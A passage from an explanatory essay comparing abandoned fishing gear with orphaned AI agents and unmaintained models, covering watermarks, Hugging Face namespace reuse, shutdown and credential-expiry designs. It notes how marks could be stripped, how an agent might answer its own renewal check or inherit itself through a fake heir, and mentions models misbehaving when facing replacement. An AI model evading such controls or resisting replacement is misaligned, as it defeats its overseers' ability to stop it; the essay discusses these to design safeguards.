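A developer can also prepare for tracing before release. In a simple form of weight watermark, the developer uses a secret key to select 10,000 weights and assign each a plus or a minus. The developer then nudges the weights so that more of their signs match the key, without noticeably changing the model's answers. In an unmarked model, about 5,000 signs would match by chance, with a standard deviation of 50. A suspect model with 5,500 matches would be ten standard deviations above chance.

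Suppose fine-tuning then scrambled half of those signs. The count would fall to about 5,250, which an unmarked model would reach by chance only about once in 3.5 million tries. The watermark would still be convincing, but repeated changes would eventually erase it. Someone who knew how it worked could also reorder the model's neurons, which moves the marked weights without changing what the model does. These figures are invented, and practical schemes are more elaborate.

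*EverTracer* (2025) describes a fingerprint that the developer adds to a model and later detects through probabilities. It reports that, in tests with four kinds of merging, the fingerprint survived better than rival methods. The pruning tests removed only 5 or 20 per cent of the model, because heavier pruning made the models worse. A thief who removed enough of a model to destroy the fingerprint might therefore also make the model not worth stealing.

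The way watermarks work suggests they have a particular weakness when a model is unmaintained, because someone has to keep the key. If Alpha's developer lost it when the company closed, nobody could check for the mark. Publishing the key would let anyone check but would also make the mark easier to remove. The developer could instead leave it with a trusted archive. A statistical test doesn't need a key, but it needs a copy of Alpha or access to a working one, so an archive of old models would also be useful.

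### When someone else takes an abandoned name

Many programs download a model by its name without checking any of this evidence. In 2025, *Model Namespace Reuse*, from Palo Alto Networks' security team Unit 42, showed why this is risky. Model names on Hugging Face combine the author's account name with a title. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that when an author deleted an account, someone else could register the same account name. The new holder could then publish a different model under the old name, and programs that still used that name would download a model from the wrong party.

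The researchers demonstrated the problem on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and reported it to both companies and to Hugging Face. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* adds that thousands of open-source projects remained vulnerable. A crew that swaps the buoy on a FAD gives the same object a new owner's number. Putting a new model under the old owner's name is more dangerous because the people relying on that name have no reason to check.

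OODA Loop reports that the experts advise requesting one specific saved version of a model and keeping it in trusted storage. A program set up this way won't receive later fixes, but that is no loss if nobody maintains the model. A hosting site could also protect users who don't hear this advice by permanently blocking reuse of deleted accounts' names.

### Warning people who use the copies

Most of these methods start with a suspect model and look for its source. When somebody finds a flaw in Alpha, it is harder to find everyone who uses a descendant. Declared lineage helps with public models, because a hosting site could post a warning on every page that names Alpha as an ancestor. But a private copy on a hospital's own computers would not appear in any search.

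Users of private copies could check their own models. If an archive kept reference copies of models with known flaws, a hospital could compare its model with them without disclosing that it had a copy. Somebody would still have to decide that fixing or replacing the model was worth the cost, just as somebody has to decide that a fish aggregating device is worth retrieving even when everyone knows where it is.

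## Duties to shut down or hand over

Under EU and UK law, a skipper who loses a net must try to retrieve it and, if that fails, report the loss. Companies have no general duty of this kind for AI agents left without an owner, although several laws and guidelines now cover parts of one.

### The skipper's duties

The European Union's amended Fisheries Control Regulation requires catching vessels to carry equipment for retrieving their lost gear, including FADs and buoys, so the duty begins before they leave port. The earlier text, consolidated in January 2024 (European Union, 2024), let countries exempt boats under 12 metres long that stayed in their home country's territorial waters or never spent more than 24 hours at sea. The amendment drops this exemption. The UK government's 2016 guidance, *Marking of fishing gear, retrieval and notification of lost gear*, keeps it but does not mention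 the length limit. The guidance still calls British boats "Union fishing vessels".

The amendment may have opened a gap for FADs. The old duties applied to all fishing vessels, but the new ones apply only to vessels equipped or used to catch fish. Tuna companies often use separate support vessels to set and tend FADs, and a support vessel that catches nothing seems to fall outside the new duties.

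A skipper who loses gear must try to retrieve it as soon as possible. Neither the EU nor the UK sets a minimum effort, so a crew that drags a hook over the spot once and leaves has arguably complied.

If the attempt fails, a UK skipper has 24 hours to give the fisheries authorities five details: the boat's name and number, the type of gear, when the crew lost it, where, and what they did to get it back. EU skippers used to have the same deadline, but they now record the loss in the boat's electronic logbook, adding the gear's approximate size. Skippers of boats of 12 metres or more must send in the logbook at least once a day, and those of smaller boats before they start landing their catch. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2196* (2025) has applied to logbooks since 10 January 2026, with a longer transition for some requirements on small boats.

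Putting the report in the logbook should help, because the skipper has to send the logbook anyway. The country where the boat is registered must pass the report on to the country whose waters the gear is in. The Commission must also publish a compilation of each year's losses by the end of the following year, so the figures for 2026 should appear by the end of 2027. Researchers could then compare them with the losses fishers admit in surveys.

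### When recovery fails

A skipper who tries to retrieve lost gear, fails and reports the loss has complied with these rules and can leave the gear on the seabed. If the authorities later retrieve gear that nobody reported, they may charge the skipper for the cost. This gives skippers a financial reason to report, but only if they expect the authorities to work out whose gear it was.

In the UK, a skipper, owner or charterer who fails to retrieve or report lost gear can face an unlimited fine, and a court can confiscate the gear. The authorities may instead offer a penalty of up to £10,000. The EU has added illegal disposal of gear at sea to its list of serious infringements, which can put points on the licence holder's and the skipper's records. According to *New EU Rules on Fishing Gear Marking* (Goldmanis, 2025), the disposal must be deliberate and must also be likely to cause serious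 damage, take place in a restricted area or involve certain prohibited gear. It will usually be as difficult to prove that a crew didn't look very hard for a net as to prove that the crew lost it on purpose.

Port fees affect whether crews bring ruined nets ashore. If a port charges for each net it takes, a crew that obeys the law and brings one back has to pay. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/883* (2019) addresses this by requiring a fee that ships pay whether or not they deliver any waste. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Port facilities for waste from ships, including cargo residues*, says the fee also applies to fishing vessels. Under this system, dumping a net saves a crew only the trouble of bringing it ashore.

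For port waste fees to work, crews have to know what they have paid for. In *New port reception facilities proposal*, a comment on the draft directive, the campaign group Seas At Risk warned that EU ports' differing ways of charging caused confusion and might contribute to illegal dumping. The group wanted ports to make clear to ships that they had paid and had a right to leave their waste.

The EU also plans a procedure for skippers to report worn-out gear and return it to port. Goldmanis listed this among the changes the Commission was discussing in February 2025. But the rules the Commission adopted that October cite its powers over marking, not its power to create this procedure, so the procedure may not exist yet.

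### A shutdown sequence for agents

A comparable duty for agents would also have to begin before anything went wrong. The deployer would need a record of where the agent runs, what starts it, which credentials it holds and who uses its output, just as a fishing boat needs retrieval equipment. When the agent's owner leaves, the deployer could work through six steps. The sequence is an inference from the fishing rules and existing advice on managing software identities.

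1. Name a successor. A particular person has to accept the agent, and if nobody does, the remaining steps shut it down.
2. Stop the scheduled tasks. These include any background scripts the agent has started and any web address that outsiders can use to wake it.
3. Revoke the credentials. If the agent has a new owner, the deployer replaces them, so that the old owner can no longer use them.
4. Deprovision the identity, unless the agent is staying in use.
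5. Settle the stored data and money. Someone saves the records that the organisation must keep, deletes the rest, and moves any balance before destroying the key to the agent's wallet.
6. Tell the people who depend on the agent that it has stopped or has a new owner.

In practice, the order has to be flexible. People who rely on the agent need notice both before and after it stops, and someone has to export an account's records before deleting it. Stopping the tasks before revoking the credentials makes the agent less likely to lose access halfway through a payment. But if someone has stolen the credentials, revoking them comes first.

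AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, covers much of the preparation for shutting down an agent. It recommends recording each agent's purpose, owner, start date and dependencies, and flagging agents that have not run for some time. The organisation reviews a flagged agent before deprecating and then decommissioning it, because agents for tax season, quarterly reports or disaster recovery can sit idle for months and still be essential. The guidance also promotes Amazon's own products, but a list of dependencies would be useful on any system because it shows whom to warn. However, the guidance relies on the agent's owner to carry out the review, and an orphaned agent has no owner.

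Employees also need an easy way to hand over an agent they no longer want. If they are reprimanded for admitting to an unapproved agent, it is safer for them to leave it running. They would have less reason to do so if the IT team accepted any agent without blaming them or billing their department, just as a fishing crew has less reason to dump old gear at sea when the port fee it has already paid covers disposal.

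### Why revoking a credential isn't enough

Revoking an agent's credential leaves its account in place, and someone or something may be able to issue a new credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that an organisation retiring an agent must also permanently remove its identity. Every connected system then has to delete the agent's permissions.

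One way to send that instruction is SCIM, a standard companies use to create, change and remove employees' accounts. South describes an experimental extension that would give each agent its own record, with named owners, so that deleting the record would start the cleanup in other systems. The paper also recommends automating transfers of ownership so that an agent's management doesn't depend on one employee.

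The deletion only affects systems that receive the instruction. South considers existing methods adequate for simple uses within one organisation but finds serious gaps when agents work across several. Reid and colleagues similarly conclude that deployers lose the ability to apply controls in general as agents cross organisational boundaries. Some services also let any program register itself and receive credentials without any link to a real person or company. If the owner of such an agent left, the service could not tell whose agent it was or whom to ask.

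### An employee leaves and the agent keeps its key

Suppose Priya, who works in a company's accounts department, builds an agent that checks suppliers' invoices every Friday and queues the payments. The agent reads the invoices in her mailbox and a shared folder. It has its own key to the accounting system so that it won't stop each time she changes her password. It also has an account on one supplier's website. Priya takes another job, and on her last day the IT department disables her login.

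The table shows what happens if the company discovers the agent's remaining access one piece at a time.

| What the company does | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Disables Priya's login | Read the shared folder and queue payments with its own key |
| Revokes the key | Request a new one, because its identity still has permission to do so |
| Deletes the agent's identity | Log in to the supplier's website, which the company doesn't control |
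| Has the supplier close the account | Run scripts on its server and add to the cloud bill |
| Shuts down the server | Nothing, unless someone restores a backup |

The agent may be more dangerous after Priya's login stops working, because it can still queue payments from invoices in the shared folder but can no longer access the emails in which suppliers correct those invoices.

Under the six-step sequence, Priya's manager would have to find someone to take over the agent before Priya left. If a colleague called Tom agreed, the company would move the agent to a shared mailbox, give it a new key under the accounts department's name and cancel the old one, and the payments would continue. If nobody agreed, the company would shut the agent down and someone would check the invoices by hand the following Friday.

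This duty should fall mainly on the company, because Priya no longer has any right to log in, whereas a skipper is usually still nearby when the crew discovers a loss. Priya can help mainly by telling the company about the agent before she leaves. Most employers already ask departing staff to return laptops and door passes, and adding a question about agents to that checklist would make disclosure routine, as the logbook does for lost gear. The question would still miss agents that an employee had forgotten or wanted to hide.

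### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires withdrawal or recall mainly when an AI system is dangerous or breaks the rules. Withdrawal means preventing a system already in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer with reason to think one of its high-risk systems breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and deployers. A deployer with reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must stop using it and notify the developer or distributor and the authorities.

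An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. Withdrawing an open-weight model would presumably mean removing the official download. In a recall, the developer could do little more than ask people to delete their copies.

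An owner's departure alone does not trigger any of these duties. Priya's agent probably would not count as high-risk anyway, because checking invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Support periods and voluntary guidance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to dealing with abandonment. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must handle security flaws throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless they expect people to use the product for less time. They must tell buyers the month and year when support ends. A manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer meet its duties must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes.

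That last duty is the closest equivalent to the skipper's report, because it applies even if the product has harmed nobody. However, it requires notice and does not require anyone to find a successor.

The Act would probably cover an agent that a company sells as software. It is less clear whether it would cover a bare file of weights, because it defines software in terms of computer code. The Act also concerns flaws that an attacker could exploit, so its duty to fix security flaws may not help if a model gives dangerous advice about a drug without any attack, as Alpha did in the earlier example.

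The Act places lighter duties on open-source "stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source products meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't have to promise a support period and can't be fined under the Act. A hobbyist who publishes a model without any commercial activity generally has no duties. Requiring volunteers to maintain their models for five years would probably deter many of them from publishing, so this exemption is reasonable, but it leaves many abandoned models outside the rules.

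NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists considerations such as data retention, leaks after shutdown, other systems that depend on the AI, and users' emotional entanglement with it. These match the last two steps of the agent sequence fairly well.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends giving an agent its own identity, which organisations may need to tie to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It also recommends preparing ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Linking Priya's agent to her department would have helped the company find it after she left. A plan for malfunctions might not have helped, because the agent was doing exactly what she built it to do.

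### Owners who die or go bankrupt

An agent's owner can't name a successor or revoke a key after death. An executor normally takes charge of the owner's property, which may include the agent's money and its contract with a host, but can't close an account that nobody knows about. A list of agents, hosts and recovery keys, stored securely with the will, might therefore be more useful than a new legal power to shut agents down.

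The person who takes over a bankrupt company's property has to raise money for its creditors and may have little reason to spend any on an orderly shutdown of its AI agents. An agent that earns money might attract a buyer. But in the United States, a bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that is burdensome or nearly worthless, which could include an agent that only incurs costs.

In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about toxic waste, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. By analogy, a specific safety rule on shutting down dangerous agents might bind a trustee, while a general expectation of good practice probably would not. No court appears to have decided this question for AI.

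The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documents for ten years, and each EU country must set conditions for keeping those documents available if a developer goes bankrupt. These rules preserve information that a successor would need, but they don't provide anyone to take over the system.

### The fictional inheritance standard

Hu and Fangting designed their fictional standard, ERC-42424, for agents on a blockchain that nobody can switch off. They consider terminating such an agent, setting it free or passing it to an heir. Termination is impossible under their assumptions, and nobody is responsible for an agent that has been set free, so the standard requires inheritance.

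In one design, an agent's owner names an heir while alive. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a jointly governed commons. The design extends ERC-7878, an existing proposal to let people leave digital tokens in a will.

Hu and Fangting then attack and defend their own rules with help from large language models. A thief could bribe people to certify that a living owner had died, and the system would hand over the agent automatically. Someone who held a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep collecting the agent's income. An heir would also have a financial reason to kill the owner.

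One defence against false reports of an owner's death is to require several independent witnesses, who lose money if they lie. Another is to delay transfers so that an owner wrongly reported dead can stop them by proving to be alive. These defences bring back the registrars and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. They also don't prevent an attack in which the agent hires people to pass identity checks, creates a fake human heir and inherits itself through that heir.

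Life insurance and ordinary wills also create an incentive to kill, and courts in many countries prevent killers from inheriting. The blockchain version is worse because an anonymous heir could receive the agent before a court knew about it. An office agent like Priya's avoids most of these problems, since the company can phone the proposed successor and shut the agent down if nobody accepts.

The self-inheriting agent is harder to rule out, because ERC-42424 can check that an owner has the right credentials but not that a real person is supervising the agent. ERC-42424 also leaves open what happens to an agent that every heir refuses, and acknowledges that owners could ignore the standard. Automatic expiry would avoid the need for proof of death, because the agent would stop unless a living person renewed it.

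### The case against compulsory shutdown

A law could require deployers to shut down every agent without an owner, and developers to withdraw every model they no longer maintain, but some people would lose systems they rely on. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, some because they had built their work around the model and others because they had become attached to it, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment to a model is a reason to give them more warning, even though it doesn't prove that the model is good for them.

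Shutdown can also make research impossible to repeat. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used it. Other researchers would have been unable to check those results on the same model. OpenAI then said it would continue to give researchers access. Open-weight models avoid this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy, so requiring developers to erase old models would remove one of the main advantages of open weights.

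Some developers have committed to preserving retired models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, the possibility that models have welfare, and tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement.

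These objections apply more strongly to deletion than to stopping a service. A developer can close a hosted model to the public and keep its weights in storage. A company can stop an agent and remove its identity but keep its instructions and logs so that someone can rebuild it or investigate what it did. But a developer's promise to preserve a model may lapse if the company closes, which is when a custodian matters most. An independent archive would be safer if it could protect unreleased weights.

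Storing a system doesn't help people who need it to keep running. A rule could protect them by letting any competent successor take over and, if nobody did, requiring a period of notice before shutdown. Agents dangerous enough to stop at once would be exempt. The notice period would need a firm end date, or a deployer could keep an unsupervised agent running indefinitely by claiming to be looking for a new owner.

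The developer of an open-weight model can hand over responsibility for the official version by transferring the download page, the account name and the address for reporting flaws to a willing successor, perhaps a foundation. If nobody is willing, the developer could at least post a dated notice on the page telling companies that use the model that they must maintain their own copies or replace them.

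## Designing gear, agents and models to become harmless when left alone

Reporting a lost net or handing over an agent depends on someone taking action, but some fishing gear is designed to become harmless even if nobody does anything. Washington State requires crab fishers to fasten every pot with cord that rots, so a pot that is never retrieved eventually opens.

### Rot cord

eRegulations' *Statewide Gear Rules* lists three ways to use the cord, known as rot cord or escape cord. A fisher can use it to secure the hook or strap that holds down the lid, to sew shut an escape panel of three inches by five, or to tie on the lid itself. The cord must be untreated cotton, hemp, jute or sisal, no more than an eighth of an inch thick. Microbes in the water break it down until it snaps. A fisher who is still using the pot replaces the cord before then.

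In *Escape Cord Degradation Rates in Port Townsend, WA*, Redekopp, Fisher and colleagues (2006) tested how long escape cord takes to degrade. They lowered crab pots from a pier between May and September 2006, testing eight cords in three arrangements, with three samples of each, and tugged every loop lightly once a week.

| Cord | Days until it broke |
|---|---|
| Hemp, two thicknesses | 30 to 64 |
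| Sisal | 44 to 57 |
| Jute | 64 to 78 |
| Thin cotton | 57 to 71 |
| Medium cotton | 78 to 106 |
| Thick cotton | 92 to 117 |
| Cotton and polyester blend | None of the nine samples broke |

Most crabbers in Puget Sound used the thick cotton cord, which was the slowest to break of the legal cords in the trial. Redekopp and colleagues estimated from an older Canadian experiment that a lost pot kills one to three crabs before it opens if it has cotton cord, and fewer than one on average if it has hemp. They estimated that a pot with no cord kills about nine in the first year and more after that.

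But crabbers have a good reason to prefer the slow cord. If a cord breaks on a working pot, the owner can lose up to 40 legal crabs, worth $144 at the time. The owner bears that loss alone, whereas everyone who fishes there shares the loss when a cord breaks too late.

Cotton lasts much longer in some places. Cerbule and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which cotton twine took about a year and a half to release the crabs. Norway has required cotton twine in snow crab pots since 2024, and the twine must leave a hole at least 20 centimetres wide when it breaks. Pots lost in the Barents Sea between 2012 and 2024 have no such twine.

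Researchers in Sitka, Alaska, once sewed biodegradable panels into pots, but the panels never degraded because the water was too cold, according to KCAW's *Researchers look to reduce ghost fishing in Alaska* (2019). Later they gave sport fishers pots with biodegradable hinges, and the first batch failed almost immediately. Sitka Sound Science Center's *Hinged on Success* (2022) calls the performance of ordinary rot cord "highly variable".

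### A panel that lasts longer in use

A pot may stay shut even when its fastening rots on time. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science's *Marine Debris Project* explains that barnacles and sponges grow over hinges and detachable panels and hold them in place. The institute's solution was a panel that dissolves completely and leaves a hole in the side of the pot.

The panel is made of PHA, a polyester that some bacteria produce to store energy and others eat. VIMS's *Polyhydroxyalkanoate (PHA) biodegradable escape panel* describes how ultraviolet light sets back the bacteria on the panel each time a crew hauls the pot into daylight, so they have to grow again. On a lost pot, the bacteria stay in the dark and eat without interruption. Hauling the pot therefore delays its opening without the crew having to remember anything.

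In *Use of Fully Biodegradable Panels to Reduce Derelict Pot Threats to Marine Fauna* (2012), Bilkovic, Havens and colleagues tested whether the panels deterred crabs. Commercial fishers set pots with panels beside standard pots at five locations in Chesapeake Bay from March to November. The two kinds of pot caught legal crabs of comparable number, weight and size at every location and in every period. That is a good result for the design, although the researchers' college has licensed it to a company and the researchers share in any revenue. The panel takes about a year to disappear, or eight to 12 months according to Scientific American, so a lost pot could keep catching crabs for much longer than one with cotton cord in Puget Sound.

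### Nets that weaken and FADs that don't tangle

A gillnet has no lid to open, so it becomes harmless only if the mesh itself breaks down. Older nets did break down, because fishers made them from hemp and cotton. *Influence of knot strength on the mechanical performance of a biodegradable gillnet* recounts that synthetic fibres replaced these materials in the 1960s. The difficulty now is making a net that catches as well as nylon while in use but rots after it is lost.

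Grimaldo, Herrmann and colleagues tested biodegradable gillnets from a commercial boat off northern Norway in autumn 2018 (*Effect of mechanical properties of monofilament twines on the catch efficiency of biodegradable gillnets*, 2020). They alternated pairs of nylon and biodegradable plastic nets along the same string and recorded the catch from 21 deployments. With twine of the same thickness, the biodegradable nets caught 62 per cent as many cod as the nylon ones (95 per cent interval 51 to 74) and 83 per cent as many saithe, a relative of cod.

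Biodegradable twine is weaker than nylon, so the researchers also tested a thicker version that matched nylon's strength when new. It did no better, catching 55 per cent as many cod as nylon. (The counts from all the hauls give 43 per cent, or 56 per cent excluding one haul in which nylon caught 100 cod and the thicker nets caught 12.) Grimaldo and colleagues suspect that the material stretches too easily and lets fish push through. After 21 deployments, the biodegradable nets had also lost 14 to 17 per cent of their strength, while the nylon had lost none.

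If each net catches 62 per cent as much cod, a fisher would need about 1.6 times as many nets to catch the same amount. If losses rose in proportion, the lost nets would together catch about as many cod a day as before. The benefit would then depend entirely on how much sooner the nets fell apart, which the trial did not measure. Gilman and colleagues note that less durable materials in general can make fishing less profitable, and suggest that preventing losses and recovering gear quickly may win more support.

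Drifting FADs have a simpler remedy. Many had old netting hanging beneath the raft, where sharks and turtles got caught. Filmalter and colleagues (2013), in *Looking behind the curtain*, estimated that such netting killed between 480,000 and 960,000 silky sharks a year in the Indian Ocean. A non-entangling FAD uses rope or canvas instead of mesh, and the western Pacific's tuna commission has banned mesh in any part of a FAD since January 2024. This works without a trigger because there is never any mesh to entangle an animal. A FAD can still damage a reef when it drifts ashore, so designers also try to build the raft and its ropes from materials that rot, although the satellite buoy does not.

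### Whether fishers use rot cord

In 2018 divers working for a fisheries consultancy pulled up 211 lost crab pots near Everett, Washington. Of these, 86 per cent had legal rot cord, according to Natural Resources Consultants' *Port Gardner & Mukilteo 2018 Derelict Fishing Gear Removal Project* (2018). About 26 per cent of commercial pots lacked legal cord, compared with 6 per cent of sport pots.

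Seventy-five of the pots could still catch crabs. Seventeen had no legal cord, and on 56 the cord had not rotted yet. On the last two the cord was gone, but the rubber straps that help hold the lid down were keeping it shut. So even in a place with fairly good compliance, most of the pots that could still catch crabs had legal cord that rotted too slowly or had not been in the water long enough.

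Northwest Straits Foundation's *Escape Cord Outreach Evaluation* (2008) surveyed boaters and found that 87 per cent of crabbers had escape cord with them and 82 per cent of those had it on all their pots, so about 71 per cent of crabbers had it on every pot. Lost pots may differ from the pots people bring home.

Some of the rest probably thought they were complying. Redekopp and colleagues note that crabbers buy synthetic cord by mistake, and that the usual test is to light the end, since natural fibre burns and synthetic fibre melts. The pot's design matters too. NOAA's *Crab Pot Escapement Study Underway in Washington* reports that up to 30,000 crabs a year die in Puget Sound in pots whose design hinders escape even after the cord has gone.

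An open pot isn't quite harmless either. Crabs are attracted to structure on the seabed even without bait, and Scheld, Bilkovic and Havens argue in *The Dilemma of Derelict Gear* (2016) that derelict pots draw them away from working ones. The researchers expect escape mechanisms to reduce this effect but not eliminate it.

### Expiry for agents

A pot fitted with rot cord becomes harmless unless someone acts to prevent it, so nobody has to find it, identify its owner or even know that it is missing. Engineers call this kind of control a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep pressed to stop the brakes from coming on.

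Most software has the opposite default. An agent's key works until someone cancels it, and, as earlier examples showed, the person who would cancel it may have left. Applying the fishing principle to agents is an inference, but the parts already exist:

- A short-lived credential stops working after minutes or hours, and the agent's software has to request another.
- A permission with an end date limits how long those requests succeed.
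- A spending cap limits what the agent can use up before someone notices.
- An owner check-in requires a person to show, at intervals, that they are still there and still want the agent.

The check-in matters most for orphaned agents. Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft, because a stolen key soon expires. They do little to stop an agent whose owner is gone if it can keep requesting new ones.

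A spending cap of $50 a month that resets automatically lets a forgotten agent spend $50 a month for as long as the card works, but a prepaid balance that only the owner can top up will eventually run out. Neither limit has much effect on an agent that earns money in its own wallet, as the Spore.fun agents did.

### One renewal cycle

Suppose the company gives the invoice agent, which Priya built and Tom inherited, credentials that last an hour and a permission that lasts 90 days.

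1. On day 0, Tom logs in with a security key that he keeps on his key ring and approves the agent. The company's identity service records his name, what the agent may do, and the end date.
2. Every Friday, the agent's software asks the service for a credential. The service checks that the permission is still valid and issues one for an hour. Tom does nothing.
3. On day 76, the service sends Tom a summary. It shows how many payments the agent queued, which folders it opened and which permissions it never used.
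4. If Tom still wants the agent, he logs in with the security key again, perhaps removes a permission it doesn't need, and the 90 days start over.
5. If he doesn't respond by day 83, the service asks his manager.
6. On day 90, with no answer from anyone, the service refuses new credentials for making payments. The agent can still read invoices and list those due, which gives the accounts department a chance to notice. Two weeks later it loses that access as well.

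If owners leave at random points in a 90-day renewal cycle, payment access lasts another 45 days on average and never much more than 90. In the earlier example, organisations orphaned 50 agents a year and 150 were running at once, most of them on corporate accounts that would have kept paying for 14 years. If every agent needed a real renewal every 90 days, with no extra read-only period, the number running would fall to about six (50 × 45 / 365). Expiry reduces the number far more than preventing a few losses would, because it removes the long-lived cases.

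Shorter renewal periods look better still, but they wear people out. Someone responsible for 20 agents would get about 81 requests a year on a 90-day cycle and 1,040 on a weekly one. South warns that people who face too many authorisation requests will approve them by reflex, and a reflexive approval proves only that somebody is at the keyboard. More frequent renewals would also stop more wanted agents by accident. If owners accidentally miss 2 per cent of renewals, about 8 per cent of wanted agents would stop at least once a year with four renewals a year, and 65 per cent with 52.

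### When renewal stops meaning anything

Website certificates show what happens when credentials expire quickly. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, chose a 90-day lifetime in 2015 partly to push site owners to automate renewal, and the policy succeeded. The industry now plans to cut the maximum for all public certificates to 47 days by March 2029, which few sites could manage by hand. But automated renewal also means that a site can keep a valid certificate for years after anyone last looked at it.

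Some services try to detect neglect by watching for use. Google cancels an app's long-term access to an account if the app hasn't used it for six months. This cuts off a dormant agent, but an abandoned agent that runs every Friday keeps its own access alive. A crab pot's panel would have the same flaw if it lasted longer the more crabs the pot caught. The VIMS panel avoids this because its lifespan depends on hauling, which requires a crew.

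A check-in can fail the same way if the agent can answer it. GitHub switches off scheduled tasks in a public project after 60 days with no activity, so developers published add-ons that make small automatic changes to keep the tasks running. An agent that reads Tom's mailbox could likewise follow a renewal link sent there, even with no intention of escaping control, because people ask agents to handle routine requests like this. The proof therefore has to come through something the agent cannot reach, such as the key on Tom's key ring.

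South points out that when agents start other agents, there are no clear ways to narrow permissions at each step. A sensible minimum would be that a helper's permission expires no later than that of the agent that started it. Otherwise Tom could let the invoice agent's permission lapse and leave its helper running.

Like the two pots with rubber straps, an agent may keep working after its permission expires because something else still gives it access, perhaps an old password in a script or an account at a supplier. The best way to find out is to let a permission lapse on purpose, on a quiet day with people watching, and see whether the agent stops.

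Agents can also stop when they shouldn't. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people, including O2's customers in Britain. A crabber whose cord breaks early loses at most $144, but a hospital may rely on an agent to monitor a vaccine fridge's temperature. The safe state for that agent is to keep monitoring and sound an alarm, but be able to do nothing else. Deployers need to choose the safe state for each agent, and they shouldn't let one start a job it can't finish before its permission ends.

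Owners who suffer a few of these interruptions will ask for a key that never expires, much as crabbers choose the thickest legal cord. Companies can enforce a limit more easily than fisheries officers can, because an identity service can refuse to issue permanent keys, while an officer has to inspect pots one by one.

### Licences that ask users to update

None of this works for open weights, which run without a credential. Some developers have tried using licence terms to keep users up to date. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model". It also reserves the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer has no connection to a file on someone's own disk.

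The clause does not change the default, so the old model keeps running if the user does nothing. It also has no effect once a developer stops releasing new versions, which is when users most need help. And it conflicts with the advice to pin one saved version of a model as protection against someone taking over its name.

Users may not want an updated model. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, on images filtered to remove sexual material. Many users complained that the new version was worse and kept using the old one. A licence can give a developer grounds to sue users who don't update, but Stability AI was unlikely to sue thousands of hobbyists over an old image generator.

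### Weights that expire

A weight file is a list of numbers, so it can't enforce an expiry date itself. A developer can write a program that refuses to load the file after a certain date, but anyone with the weights can load them with a different program. To enforce an expiry date, the developer has to keep users from having the weights in usable form.

One way to make abandoned models harmless is to tie them to particular hardware. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposes preventing theft by training a network with a secret key so that it gives good answers only on chips that contain the key. To make the model expire, the chip would also need a clock that its owner couldn't change and a key that lapsed unless the developer renewed it.

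Such a model would stop by default if its developer disappeared, just as a lost pot opens. But it would hardly still be open, because researchers could not examine the weights or repeat old experiments. A company's bankruptcy could also disable every product built on its model at once. The developer could reduce that risk by leaving renewal keys with an archive, which would have to decide whether to keep an unmaintained model running. The protection would also end once somebody extracted a usable copy. No major open-weight model appears to have been released this way.

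*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a way of training a model to make it harder for people to adapt to a harmful task. The safeguard is there from the first day, as in a non-entangling FAD, and the model does not expire, despite the paper's title.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Protection from the first day is probably the best available for a model that nobody can recall. The most direct method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of a leading open model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot published the weights in November.

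The filter lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5 per cent to 81. The previous Kimi model had scored only 33 per cent, so the filtered model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. This is probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming and patient problem-solving, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Filtering should work better for subjects that depend on specialised facts.

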